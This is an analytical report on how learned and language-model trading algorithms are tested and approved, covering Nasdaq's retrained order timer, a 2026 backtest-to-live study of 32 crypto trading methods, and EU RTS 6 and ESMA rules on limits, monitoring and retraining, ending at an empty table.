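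When a firm signs off each version of a model, a person reviews that version's test results before authorising it. This takes staff time and causes delay, and the model in use may be out of date, but someone can always say who accepted the current version and why. For Nasdaq's timer, the SEC instead approved the conditions under which the exchange may replace one version with another. (Under EU rules on trading firms, retraining may count as a material change.) Nasdaq's filing is unclear about who applies the SEC's conditions. In one place the exchange determines whether a retrained version is better, and in another "the System" does. The filing does not identify anyone who must approve each week's version.

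This arrangement depends heavily on the weekly comparison. If each retrained model is no better or worse than the old one, it will still look better on a limited sample of data about half the time, so Nasdaq could replace the model some 26 times a year by chance alone. That may do little harm, because the limits stay the same. Comparing models on simulated trades is a bigger problem, because a flaw in the simulator affects the old and new versions alike, and no number of weekly tests will reveal it.

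The 10 percent warning compares each version with the one before it, not with the version the SEC saw. Suppose four versions in a row each reduce fill rates by 9 percent while improving mark-outs enough to pass the test. Fill rates would then be 31 percent lower than at the start, and traders would have received no warning. Nasdaq's monthly fill-rate reports would show the decline only after it had happened. A second threshold, measured from the approved version, would close this gap.

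### The arguments over discretion and fairness

US rules define an exchange partly by its use of "established, non-discretionary methods" for matching orders. Unlike a broker, an exchange may not use judgement when handling orders. Leuchtkafer argued that the timer would break this rule, because identical orders in identical market conditions could have different waits in May and August. He pointed to IEX, a rival exchange whose rulebook sets out in detail when one of its protective order types changes price.

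Nasdaq replied that the model cannot deviate from its mathematical procedure, and that exchanges already use random timers to settle some races between orders. The SEC sided with Nasdaq because the method is fixed before each trading day and nobody at the exchange can intervene in a particular order. It declined to hold other exchanges to the level of detail in IEX's rulebook.

Leuchtkafer wanted the rule that produces each wait to be established in advance, while the SEC accepted an established method of producing the rule, within published limits. The SEC's argument is convincing for what happens within any one week. For the changes from week to week, it rests mostly on the limits, which are tight enough to restrict how much a bad version could cost an investor. The same argument would be much weaker for a model with a wider range of actions, such as one that decides how many shares to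 buy.

To assess fairness, Nasdaq compared simulated results under the old and new timers for the firms that accounted for more than 95 percent of M-ELO activity in the first quarter of 2022. It reported that all of them gained at least somewhat and that no type of firm gained unreasonably more than others. After Leuchtkafer asked about the remaining firms, Nasdaq analysed the least active ones and found that their results varied more, but that each would have had the same or a better fill rate. The SEC accepted these analyses and describes no test of its own, so the evidence on fairness also came from Nasdaq's simulator.

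Nasdaq also argued that nobody could profitably manipulate the timer, because it depends on market-wide conditions and many inputs. The SEC found this reasonable, noting that M-ELO trades made up only about 0.12 percent of the value traded in US stocks in July 2023. The argument is strongest for busy stocks, because some inputs come from the M-ELO book itself, such as the number of firms placing sell orders and the number of waiting bids. In a stock with two or three M-ELO users, a single firm could change these figures, though it would gain only a slightly different wait in a stock that hardly trades.

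### The first live results

Nasdaq began replacing its fixed timer with the learned one in April 2024 and finished by the middle of May. In June, the critic who had written the four letters sent the SEC a comparison based on Nasdaq's own monthly reports.

| Order size (shares) | Fill rate, March 2024 | Fill rate, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| 101–250 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 251–500 | 62.6% | 59.5% |
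| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| Over 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% |

Fill rates fell in every category, by 5 to 12 percent of their March level. If the simulated gain of 20.3 percent had applied to orders of 501 to 1,000 shares, their fill rate would have risen to about 62 percent instead of dropping to 47 percent. The smallest orders could not have gained 20.3 percent, because that would have raised their fill rate from 86 percent to over 100. February's fill rates were also higher than May's in every category.

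Mark-outs also worsened in six of the eight categories, by 0.1 or 0.2, presumably in basis points. They improved for trades of up to 100 shares and stayed the same for trades of 601 to 1,000. These differences are less reliable than the fill rates because the reports give mark-outs to only one decimal place, so a reported change from −0.2 to −0.3 could be almost nothing or almost 0.2.

The critic estimated that the worse mark-outs cost investors about $1.2 million in May, excluding the smallest trades, where mark-outs had improved. That looks high, because M-ELO trades averaged $625 million a day in July 2023, and at that volume a deterioration of 0.2 basis points on every trade would cost about $275,000 over May's 22 trading days. The fall in fill rates is a more serious finding than the worse mark-outs.

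The comparison has several weaknesses. The new timer reached its last symbols only in the middle of May, so the data for that month may mix the old and new timers. Two months is a small sample. Market conditions might have differed, although the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, moved in almost the same range in both months. Firms may also have changed which orders they sent. If they tried the new order type with orders that were harder to fill, fill rates would fall even if the timer was better.

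The critic suggested that Nasdaq had trained the model mostly on active stocks and then used it on thousands of others, that its tests had some other flaw, or that the reports were wrong. He also pointed to a benchmark in Nasdaq's white paper, a timer that picked its waits at random. In the simulation, the random timer raised fill rates by roughly 22 percent, about as much as the learned model did.

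If random waits do as well as learned ones on fill rates, then nearly all of the simulated gain in fills came from the shorter wait, and only better mark-outs could justify the learned model. According to the simulator, almost any wait within the approved range should have increased fill rates. If the live decline is real, the most likely cause is that the simulator misrepresents how orders meet when the wait is shorter, and weekly retraining in the same simulator would not fix that.

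### Nasdaq's own claim of improvement

Basar (2024), in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*, reports that Adena Friedman, Nasdaq's chief executive, told investors on 25 July 2024 that live volumes and fill rates for Dynamic M-ELO had each risen by 20 percent. Basar does not give the months compared, the starting level or a breakdown by order size.

Both sets of figures could be true. Small orders fill much more often than large ones, so the overall fill rate can rise while the rate in every category falls, if small orders become a larger share of the total. For example, if 40 percent of orders in March were for up to 100 shares and the rest were for 2,001 to 5,000, the average fill rate across orders would be 50.2 percent. If small orders made up 65 percent in May, the average would be 60.6 percent, an improvement of about 21 percent, even though the fill rate fell in both categories.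 Such a large shift within two months seems unlikely, and Friedman described the product as a way to get "a higher fill rate in size", which implies large orders. She may also have used figures from June, when the timer was in use for every symbol, or a different definition of fill rate.

The rise in volume is weaker evidence. It suggests that clients liked the order type or that Nasdaq sold it well, but it does not show whether the orders filled better than they would have under the old timer.

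### What a proper test would need

The public figures show that the simulated gain did not appear in the first monthly report. They cannot show that the new timer caused the decline, because they give no way to tell what would have happened in May with the old one.

Nasdaq is in a much better position to find out. For about a month, some symbols used the new timer while others still used the old one. If fill rates fell by four percentage points in the symbols that had switched and by three in similar symbols that had not, the timer would account for only about one point of the decline. Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation because the weekly statistics that Nasdaq committed to publish for each symbol cover completed shares and trades, and a fill rate also requires the number of shares ordered.

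The critic raised two further points about the conditions of approval. Nasdaq had promised to add figures on how often the wait changes to its monthly report, but he could not find them in the May edition. Nasdaq had also told traders that symbols that were newly listed or had a corporate action, such as a share split, might go back to the 10-millisecond timer between 15 and 31 May. This is a sensible precaution because the model's inputs include several days of trading history. But the approved rule allows waits of 0.25 to 2.50 milliseconds or 12 milliseconds, and he found no filing that added 10 milliseconds.

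The same rule makes a long-term comparison difficult. The cleanest way to measure the learned timer would be to keep a randomly chosen group of symbols on the old 10-millisecond wait for a few months, but Nasdaq would need the SEC's approval because its rules no longer permit that wait.

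## A 2026 experiment with 32 trading methods

Readers of Nasdaq's monthly reports could not tell whether fill rates fell because of the new timer or because May differed from March. Yu and colleagues designed an experiment that can partly separate these two kinds of cause. They moved 32 trading methods from backtesting to paper trading to trading with real money on one cryptocurrency exchange, OKX, and compared the stages over the same dates. All 32 are learned systems, although hand-written code turns their decisions into orders.

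### The methods and the stages

Twenty-four of the methods use machine learning to predict returns. Each uses 52 indicators calculated from past prices and volumes to rank ten large cryptocurrencies by predicted return, then buys the top-ranked ones. Two more, MacroHFT and EarnHFT, are reinforcement-learning policies that trade only Ethereum. Three rely directly on language models, and the last three are agents, which add a memory of earlier decisions or divide the work among several models. The benchmark is buying Bitcoin at the start and holding it.

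Yu and colleagues trained the methods on data from 2021 to 2023, chose settings such as position limits and leverage on 2024 data, and backtested on 2025 data. Fourteen methods then paper traded in OKX's test environment from 4 June to 21 September 2026. Four of those also traded real money from 24 August to 21 September while their paper accounts kept running. They also ran backtests over the 2026 dates, so these four methods have backtest, paper and live results from the same market.

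The backtests applied the exchange's own fees of 0.10 percent per trade for coins and 0.05 percent for perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that let a trader bet on a falling price. Every order traded immediately at the prices on offer, so the study does not test the queueing problems that a learned execution policy faces.

The plan was to promote the best methods of each family and keep their settings fixed, but there were exceptions. A neural network called GRU beat another, TRA, on all five performance measures in the 2025 backtest, yet only TRA went on to paper trading. TradingAgents had the best return, alpha and Sharpe ratio of the three agents, but only the other two appear in the paper-trading results. For the live stage, the paper mentions five methods in one place and four in another, and gives results for four. TRA later had the worst live result, so promoting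 it did not make the study's results look better. A firm's approval file would need to record who approved exceptions like these and why.

The settings also changed for DeepSeek and Qwen, the two general-purpose language models. In the 2025 backtest they traded Bitcoin futures with 10× leverage, meaning positions worth ten times the money put up, and paid a 0.10 percent fee. In paper trading the leverage was 2×, and the trading code limited each coin to 15 percent of the account. DeepSeek's backtest also switched model versions partway through. The 2025 results for these two methods therefore came from different systems than the ones that traded in 2026.

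### A changed market

In 2025, when Bitcoin fell 7.63 percent, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money and none of the other eight did. In paper trading, only two of the eight promoted machine-learning methods made money, while all six other methods did.

The backtests over the 2026 dates show where the reversal came from. The table gives the median return of the promoted methods, in percent.

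| Group | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Paper trading, same 2026 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning methods | 36.0 | −17.4 | −9.8 |
| Six other methods | −30.9 | 9.4 | 13.2 |
| Bitcoin | −7.6 | 30.4 | 30.4 |

The two backtest columns simulate trades in the same way on different dates, so the difference between them reflects mainly the market. The machine-learning methods made a large gain in the 2025 backtest but lost money in the 2026 one, and they lost slightly less in paper trading. The neural network TCN, for example, earned 62.94 percent in the 2025 backtest, lost 35.24 percent in the 2026 backtest, and lost 33.20 percent in paper trading. The collapse had already appeared in the 2026 backtest, so poor execution can't explain it.

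Some of the fall is probably due to luck in the selection, because these eight methods had nearly the best 2025 results out of 24. The other six methods could advance without good 2025 results because the study reserved places for each family.

Only two of those six, MacroHFT (38.12 percent) and Qwen (37.77 percent), beat Bitcoin, which rose 30.35 percent during paper trading. MacroHFT traded only Ethereum, so its positive alpha may simply mean that Ethereum did better than Bitcoin.

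DeepSeek's backtest shows the risk of relying on one measure. The method lost 43.30 percent in 2025 and at its worst was 96.85 percent below its peak, yet it had the highest alpha of all 32 methods, 278 percent. This is possible because alpha uses average returns, whereas an account's value compounds. An account that gains 50 percent one day and loses 40 percent the next has an average daily return of 5 percent but ends up 10 percent smaller. Yu and colleagues chose the methods for the live stage by their alpha in paper trading. That was fairly safe because leverage was low, but with highly leveraged policies the same rule could promote one that had almost wiped out its account.

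### Imperfect execution

Comparing the backtest with paper trading over the same dates removes the effect of a changed market. The two results differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points across the 14 methods. Ten of the 14 did better in paper trading, so the backtest was not consistently too optimistic. The errors were still large enough to change a decision, as XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, returned 33.95 percent in the backtest, which beat Bitcoin, but 27.53 percent in paper trading, which trailed it.

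Across the 14 methods, the size of the gap had almost no correlation (0.05) with the delay between a decision and its execution, an obvious possible cause. The delay averaged 18.6 seconds for the machine-learning methods, 187 seconds for the language models and 523 seconds for the agents. This is a weak test, since with only 14 methods a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant.

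For the language models, some of the gap may have causes other than execution. Qwen had the largest gap, with 11.35 percent in the backtest and 37.77 percent in paper trading. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and Yu and colleagues averaged three backtest runs for such methods, while a paper account records only one. Qwen's instructions also included its current positions and recent decisions, so a small difference in an early trade could lead to different decisions later. Sending the same decisions to both the simulated and the real account would isolate the effect of execution.

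### Four weeks with real money

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA (neural network) | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |

All three columns cover 24 August to 21 September, when Bitcoin rose 11.63 percent. Of the four methods, only Qwen made money, and all four had a negative alpha.

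Live returns differed from the backtest by an average of 3.2 percentage points and from paper trading by 2.9, so paper trading was only about 9 percent closer. Paper trading was much closer on alpha, with an average gap of 28.51 points against 58.85 for the backtest, and on the Sharpe ratio, with a gap of 0.94 against 1.91. The alpha figures must be annual rates, because a loss of 14.74 percent in four weeks could not otherwise produce TRA's alpha of −284 percent. An annual gap of 28.51 points is only about 2.2 points over four weeks.

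Qwen is the exception to the finding that paper trading comes closer to live results than backtesting does, as its backtest return was nearer the live one. It appeared to beat the market in paper trading, with an alpha of 15.80 percent, but its alpha with real money was −28.10 percent.

Returns fell more within the paper accounts than between paper and live trading. If the paper accounts ran without a reset, the published returns imply that by 23 August LSTM had gained about 35 percent, XGBoost 27, Qwen 25 and TRA 9, an average of 24 percent in 80 days. Over the next four weeks the paper accounts returned −0.2 percent on average, while the live accounts lost 3.0 percent. The move to real money lowered returns by 2.8 points, but most of the decline came from the change in dates, as it had between 2025 and 2026. This matters for sign-off because the approver's evidence always predates the trading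 it is meant to justify.

### Percent or per thousand

Yu and colleagues also measured the difference between the price each method meant to trade at and the price it got. For the four live methods, their text gives an average of 0.31 percent in paper trading and 1.86 percent in live trading. The table of live results has the same numbers but labels them as per thousand. On a $10,000 order, the live difference would be $186 if the figure is a percentage and $18.60 if it is per thousand.

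The price differences are much more likely to be per thousand than percent. Qwen's live orders took 151 seconds on average, and its price difference was 1.13. Bitcoin's volatility was about 41 percent a year during those weeks, so its price typically moved by about 0.9 per thousand in 151 seconds, and a move of 1.13 percent would be extraordinary. LSTM had the largest difference, 2.63, but still finished slightly ahead of its paper account, which would be surprising if its trades had executed 2.63 percent away from their intended prices. The text and tables also disagree about whether the gap between intended and executed order values is in percent or per thousand.

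The live difference is about six times the paper-trading difference under both readings. Even at 1.86 per thousand, it is nearly twice the fee for trading coins. All the published values are positive, so they probably measure only the size of the difference. An approver would also want to know the direction, because a firm loses money only when prices move against it.

### How far the results reach

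Four weeks is too short to judge profit. Qwen's live returns had a volatility of 32 percent a year, or about 9 percent over four weeks, so chance alone could easily produce a gain of 3.72 percent. The live results also come from only four methods on one exchange during a strong rise in Bitcoin, so they don't show how the methods would do in a falling market. The study did not vary order size to measure market impact.

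No reinforcement-learning method traded real money. EarnHFT lost 38.57 percent in the 2025 backtest and did not advance to paper trading. MacroHFT had the highest return of the 14 methods at the end of paper trading, but it was not among the four chosen for live trading, which were selected using the rankings on 23 August. The study offers at most indirect evidence about learned policies like those Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained, because its methods decide what to buy and sell, and none learned how to carry out a large order cheaply.

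### Other live tests of language-model traders

Researchers often call a test live when prices arrive in real time, even if the money is simulated, which is known as paper trading. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four agent designs with five language models on Tesla, BioMarin (a drug company), Bitcoin and Ethereum during August and September 2025. Each agent made one decision a day for a simulated portfolio. They concluded that such agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time" and outperform buying and holding.

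The results support this only in part. Tesla's shares rose 46.88 percent, while the best combination of agent and model earned 40.83 percent. On Bitcoin, which barely moved, only three of the 20 combinations made money. On BioMarin, whose shares fell, 16 of the 20 did better than holding the shares. The return formula omits fees and counts a day of holding as a zero return, although the text says that holding keeps the existing position. One agent design had identical returns with all five language models, which suggests that the models' answers had no effect on its trades.

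In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on US stocks and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The portfolio was also simulated. The models chose what share of it to put into each asset, and the software updated the holdings at current prices without modelling orders or their effect on prices. Models that placed high in a popular chatbot ranking did not necessarily trade better.

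In Alpha Arena, a contest that the research firm Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money without human input. *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, published by ForkLog, reports that Qwen finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost about 30 percent of their money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62 percent, slightly more than ForkLog's balance implies. DeepSeek had been more than $13,000 ahead at one point, so its small final profit depended heavily on the closing date.

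A much larger real-money test, described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), covered 3,505 accounts that users funded themselves. Agents built on a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, tokens that owe their value mostly to internet popularity, for 21 days in February and March 2026. The same laboratory's next system, which ran from June to August, used mostly paper accounts. In *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, a survey of language-model trading systems, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that most of the evidence on order execution comes from backtests, replays or dry runs.

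### What a good paper-trading record supports

A good paper-trading record is fairly strong evidence that the system works as software. The risk manager can also inspect the record, and the details can be surprising. Yu and colleagues instructed DeepSeek and Qwen to give a stop-loss, the price at which to close a losing position, with every trade. The trading code recorded these prices but placed no stop-loss orders on the exchange. Someone reading the models' answers could believe that each loss had a limit, when the actual protection came from the caps on position size.

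Paper trading can also expose faults in the backtest. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) compares a replay with the records of a trading account over 98 days and reports a correlation of 0.985 between their daily returns. The replay reproduced only 75 percent of the account's fills over the whole pilot. Building the replay exposed two faults, now corrected: it had access to future values of the VIX volatility index, and a pending order could fill twice. A high correlation does not rule out a steady shortfall. If an account earns 0.05 percentage points less than the replay every day, the correlation is perfect, but the account is about five points behind after 98 days.

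A few months of paper trading is weak evidence that a policy is profitable. A policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of returns before its average return is two standard errors above zero. Qwen had the highest Sharpe ratio of the 14 methods in paper trading, at 2.94, but over 109 days that is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero, without correcting for picking the best of 14. Bitcoin's Sharpe ratio over the same period was 1.88.

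An approver can reasonably use paper trading to reject a policy or to allow a small live pilot, with estimated costs well above the paper trading estimate. The request for approval should include a backtest and the market's return for the paper trading period, along with the number of policies that started paper trading. It should also confirm that the model version, leverage and position limits match those the firm intends to use with real money.

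## The EU rules on testing, authorising and validating trading algorithms

A good paper-trading record may persuade an approver that a policy deserves a small live pilot, but at a firm in the European Union the approver must also follow rules about what happens before and after the first real order. The basic law is MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets. The details are in a European Commission regulation known as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6). RTS 6 applies to both hand-written and learned algorithms and does not mention artificial intelligence.

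On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a briefing for national regulators on supervising algorithmic trading. It covers machine learning in several places, including the question of when a retrained algorithm needs new tests.

This section uses an invented broker in Amsterdam as its example. Its developers have trained a policy to sell 10,000 shares of a €50 stock within 30 minutes. Every minute, the policy chooses how many shares to sell and at what price. The developers want to refit it every weekend on newer data.

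### A trader who approves each order

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA considers that the rules apply even when a broker shows every order to a trader who clicks to send it, because the computer has still chosen the price and quantity.

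The click is also a weak safeguard in practice. One sale produces up to 30 orders, and a trader who approves them one at a time may not notice that together they are pushing the price down.

A model that only identifies trading opportunities falls outside the EU definition of algorithmic trading if no algorithm executes the trade. The rules do apply when the model's prediction goes into a hand-written execution program, which is the more common arrangement. At the firms the AFM surveyed in 2022, between 80 and 100 percent of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component, usually a price prediction inside hand-written trading logic.

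### Before the first real order

Articles 1 to 3 of RTS 6 concern the firm's organisation. The firm must set out who approves the development, release and later updates of its algorithms. It must also separate the trading desk from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must stay in continuous contact with the people who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the traders.

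A compliance officer can meet the "general understanding" standard without being able to train a neural network. The AFM suggested in 2023 that the standard should at least include the basics of machine learning, such as what changes when a firm replaces a linear regression with a neural network.

If the broker bought the policy from a vendor, it would still be fully responsible for it under Article 4. ESMA adds that a firm must be able to suspend an algorithm it has bought without the vendor's consent. A vendor that refits its model overnight without telling its customers would make these duties very hard to meet.

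Article 5 is the main article on testing and sign-off. Before release, the firm needs a defined method for developing and testing the algorithm, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The tests have to show that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with the rules, trades in an orderly way and keeps working in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off if necessary.

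For the Amsterdam policy, the developers could stop the price feed during a sale and check that the policy stops sending orders. They could then simulate an 8 percent price fall over five minutes and check that the policy does not speed up its selling as the price drops.

The regulation does not specify whether the designated person may come from the trading desk. A cautious firm would choose someone whose bonus does not depend on the algorithm's release.

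Article 6 requires a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm works with the exchange's order-matching system and reads its data correctly. This test can catch a policy that misreads a price field or sends an order type the exchange does not accept, but it does not check whether the policy's decisions are sensible.

Under Article 7, the firm must run most of the Article 5 tests in an environment separate from its live systems. It may build its own or use one provided by an exchange or vendor. The article doesn't specify how realistic the environment must be, so a replay in which buyers never react to the policy's orders could satisfy it. An approver who wants a more realistic test can cite Article 5, which requires the firm to adapt its testing methods to the markets where the algorithm will trade.

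Article 8 requires preset limits before release. They must cover the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. The broker might choose these:

- one stock on one exchange
- at most 500 shares, or €25,000, per order
- at most 400 orders a day
- no price more than 0.5 percent below the current midpoint
- at most 10,000 unsold shares at any time

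Under these limits, the policy can sell at most €10 million of shares a day, and the cost relative to the midpoint at the time of each order can't exceed €50,000. The limits hold whatever the neural network does, so they are more useful to an approver than a detailed explanation of the network.

The preamble to the European Commission's regulation calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage. The regulation gives no figures, minimum period or test for when a firm may raise the limits. A firm could raise them after a single quiet morning, so the person who signs the release should write down what evidence would justify doing so.

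### Checks on every order

Once the policy trades, Article 15 requires pre-trade controls on every order. They limit the order's price, value and volume, and the number of messages the firm sends.

The price limit must apply both to each order and over a period of time. The second requirement matters for a policy that sells large quantities. If each of its orders pushes the midpoint down by 0.3 percent, the price falls by about 3 percent after ten orders, but none of them breaches the 0.5 percent per-order limit because the midpoint moves with them. A limit of 1 percent over ten minutes would stop the policy after three or four orders.

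The broker also needs an execution throttle to protect against a program stuck in a loop. The throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff switches it back on. ESMA expects a similar check on large orders that an algorithm splits into small ones. If the Amsterdam program keeps sending orders of 500 shares after the sale is complete, each order passes the size limit. A running total would block the twenty-first order, because the first 20 make up the full 10,000 shares.

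ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which firms must have, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block warns the trader, who may dismiss the warning. A trader may not split an order to get around a hard block, and changing the block's limit requires a review that involves risk management and compliance. Article 15 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after risk management has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

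ESMA wants firms to code hard limits into the algorithm wherever possible. With a learned policy, developers should put these limits in the hand-written program that surrounds the neural network. Training can make a network unlikely to send a large order, but it can't guarantee that the network never will, and retraining may change its behaviour. ESMA also expects firms to consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning and other advanced techniques when they set their limits.

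### Monitoring, surveillance and the kill function

Article 16 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and either risk management or an independent risk control function. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent of its traders, and it thinks an IT department lacks the power to challenge them. The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of an unusual event. A policy that acts once a second, like the one Hafsi and Vittori trained, can make five more decisions in that time, so the automatic limits have to contain the damage until a person responds.

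That person needs the kill function, which Article 12 requires. To cancel only the faulty policy's orders, the broker must know which algorithm sent each order. Cancelling orders does not undo trades or finish the sale. If the trader stops the policy after it has sold 6,000 shares, the client still owns 4,000 that the broker promised to sell, perhaps in a falling market. Article 14 therefore requires plans for managing outstanding orders and positions, and for shutting an algorithm down without disturbing the market.

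Article 13 requires the firm to monitor all its orders and trades for manipulation, using an automated surveillance system that produces alerts by the next trading day. The system can catch patterns that checks on single orders miss, such as an algorithm repeatedly placing and cancelling large orders to influence the price, but only after other traders have lost money.

### The yearly validation

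Article 9 requires the firm to assess and validate once a year its algorithms, approval process, plans for interruptions and overall compliance. Risk management must involve staff with the necessary technical knowledge when it writes the validation report, and senior management must approve the report. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

The assessment includes the stress tests in Article 10. The firm doubles its highest number of messages and highest trading volume from the previous six months and checks that its systems can cope. If the broker handled at most three million messages in a day, it tests with six million. ESMA acknowledges that the volume test is difficult because it involves every step from creating an order to settling the trade, and it accepts a reasonable level of assurance. Both tests check the capacity of the systems, while the tests under Article 5 cover whether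 the policy makes sensible decisions during a crash.

ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in the assessment and to give reasons where they consider themselves compliant. It also encourages regulators to look at how the assessment deals with AI. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (April 2026) that it would request validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter. It named AI and the retesting of changed algorithms among its priorities.

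A yearly report suits an algorithm that changes once or twice a year. The Amsterdam policy would go through 52 versions between reports, so validators would have to examine the refitting procedure and perhaps a sample of the versions.

### Who signs

| Step | Article | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Release or substantial update | 5 | A person whom senior management has designated authorises it |
| Conformance and other tests | 6, 7 | The firm; the regulation names no signatory |
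| Preset limits at release | 8 | The firm; the regulation names no signatory |
| Material change to live systems | 11 | A person whom senior management has designated reviews it first |
| Sending an order despite a block | 15 | Risk management checks it and a designated person authorises it |
| Restart after an execution throttle | 15 | A designated member of staff |
| Real-time monitoring | 16 | The trader in charge and an independent risk control function |
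| Annual validation report | 9 | Risk management writes it, internal audit checks it, senior management approves it |

Nobody in this table has to certify that the simulator was realistic. When the person designated under Article 5 authorises the release, they accept the risk that it was unrealistic, even if the test report does not mention that risk.

### Profitability

The required tests do not cover profit, and no other article requires evidence of it. Three passages come close to requiring it. Article 5 requires test methods to address "performance", which it does not define, and requires the algorithm to keep working effectively in stressed markets. The preamble adds that a limited release should ensure that algorithms perform as expected in live trading.

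The Amsterdam policy could satisfy all three and still cost the 6 basis points per sale that its developers predicted, while a simple TWAP program costs 4. The market and credit risk limits under Article 15 only cap how much the firm can lose.

The phrase "as expected" is still useful to an approver. If the developers predicted a cost of 3 basis points and the pilot shows 6, the policy has not performed as expected, and the approver has good reason to ask why before widening the limits. MiFID II also separately requires the broker to seek the best possible result when it executes clients' orders, so a policy that consistently does worse than TWAP would be hard to defend.

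### What the briefing adds on AI

ESMA's briefing does not bind firms or national regulators, and regulators do not have to explain departures from it. The duties it repeats from RTS 6 remain binding, but its new definitions and examples only show how ESMA interprets the rules. Even so, the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises clients to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect, and the AFM is building it into its supervision.

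In the briefing, ESMA concludes from the requirement of general understanding that algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. Article 2 hardly requires this much. An officer can have a general understanding of a neural network's inputs, training and limits without being able to explain why it sold 400 shares at 10:14 instead of 300.

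A firm has many options between these two extremes. For example, the Amsterdam developers could take one market situation, widen the gap between bid and ask from one cent to five, and record how the number of shares sold changes. Repeating this for every input shows a compliance officer how the policy usually reacts. It works less well when inputs interact, because the effect of a wider gap may depend on how much time is left.

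FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, expects such explanations to reach practical limits as models become more complex. It recommends that firms focus on monitoring model outputs. The Dutch firms that the AFM surveyed in 2022 took a similar position. The AFM replied that if an algorithm seems to cause disorder, its firm must be able to explain whether the behaviour was legitimate trading. The AFM has the better argument, because a regulator investigating manipulation needs to know why the policy acted as it did, and a log of orders shows only what it did.

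### The AI Act

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts systems by risk. It bans some uses, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, and requires that people who deal with some other systems be informed. A learned trading policy very probably counts as an AI system under the Act, because the definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions or decisions.

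Trading algorithms are not on the current list of high-risk uses, so the broker does not need the conformity assessment required before high-risk systems go on the market. ESMA notes that the list is reviewed annually. The transparency duties apply to systems that interact directly with people, so they do not cover a policy that sends orders to an exchange but might cover a chatbot that takes orders from clients.

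For now, the AI Act adds very little to the Amsterdam broker's sign-off. The law firm Macfarlanes takes the same view in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. If the EU later classified trading algorithms as high-risk, the broker would have to fit the new duties into the governance arrangements it already needs under Article 1 of RTS 6.

### When retraining is a material change

RTS 6 uses several terms for significant changes but defines none of them. A "substantial update" needs authorisation under Article 5, a "material update" needs a conformance test under Article 6, and a "material change" to live systems needs a review under Article 11. The firm must record when a material change to the software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was.

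ESMA defines both a material change and a substantial update as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm. After such a change, the firm must test again. ESMA's examples of changes for which it would be good practice to consider new tests include "Retraining or modifying machine learning components" and changes to the decision rules, order types, instruments, risk limits and data feeds.

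Under the definition, nearly every refit would count, since almost any change to a network's weights may alter its behaviour, but the wording around the list only recommends that firms consider testing again. The broker would also have a weak argument that refitting changes the data and not the software. It is weak because the policy's decisions depend on the weights, and Article 7 counts databases on which the trading systems depend as part of the live environment.

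ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The risk is realistic, because the AFM found that trading firms regularly updated the weights in their models. In 2023 the AFM asked when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, but did not give an answer. The question affects investigations as well as tests, because firms tell regulators which algorithm executed each trade. If one name covers 52 versions, a regulator investigating an order from March needs to know which version was running.

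### A policy refitted every week

On the strictest reading, the broker needs new tests and a new authorisation for all 52 refits a year, while on the loosest it needs none if the code and the limits stay the same. The AFM expects firms to apply a consistent definition of material change, so the broker has to choose one and keep to it.

A workable rule could begin with changes that always require a new sign-off, such as new inputs, a different reward, new kinds of order, a different network design, more stocks or venues, and wider limits. The developers can identify these changes without measuring anything.

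For an ordinary refit, the broker has to measure how much the policy's behaviour has changed. The developers could keep a fixed set of 1,000 recorded market situations and compare how many shares each version would sell in the next minute. An unrealistic simulator cannot distort this comparison because it does not use simulated trades. Suppose the signed-off version sells 330 shares on average, and during the original approval the broker also tested versions that sold between 300 and 360. The broker then sets a limit of 30 shares in either direction from the last version that the designated person signed.

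| Version | Average shares per minute | Change from the version in use | Change from the last signed-off version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
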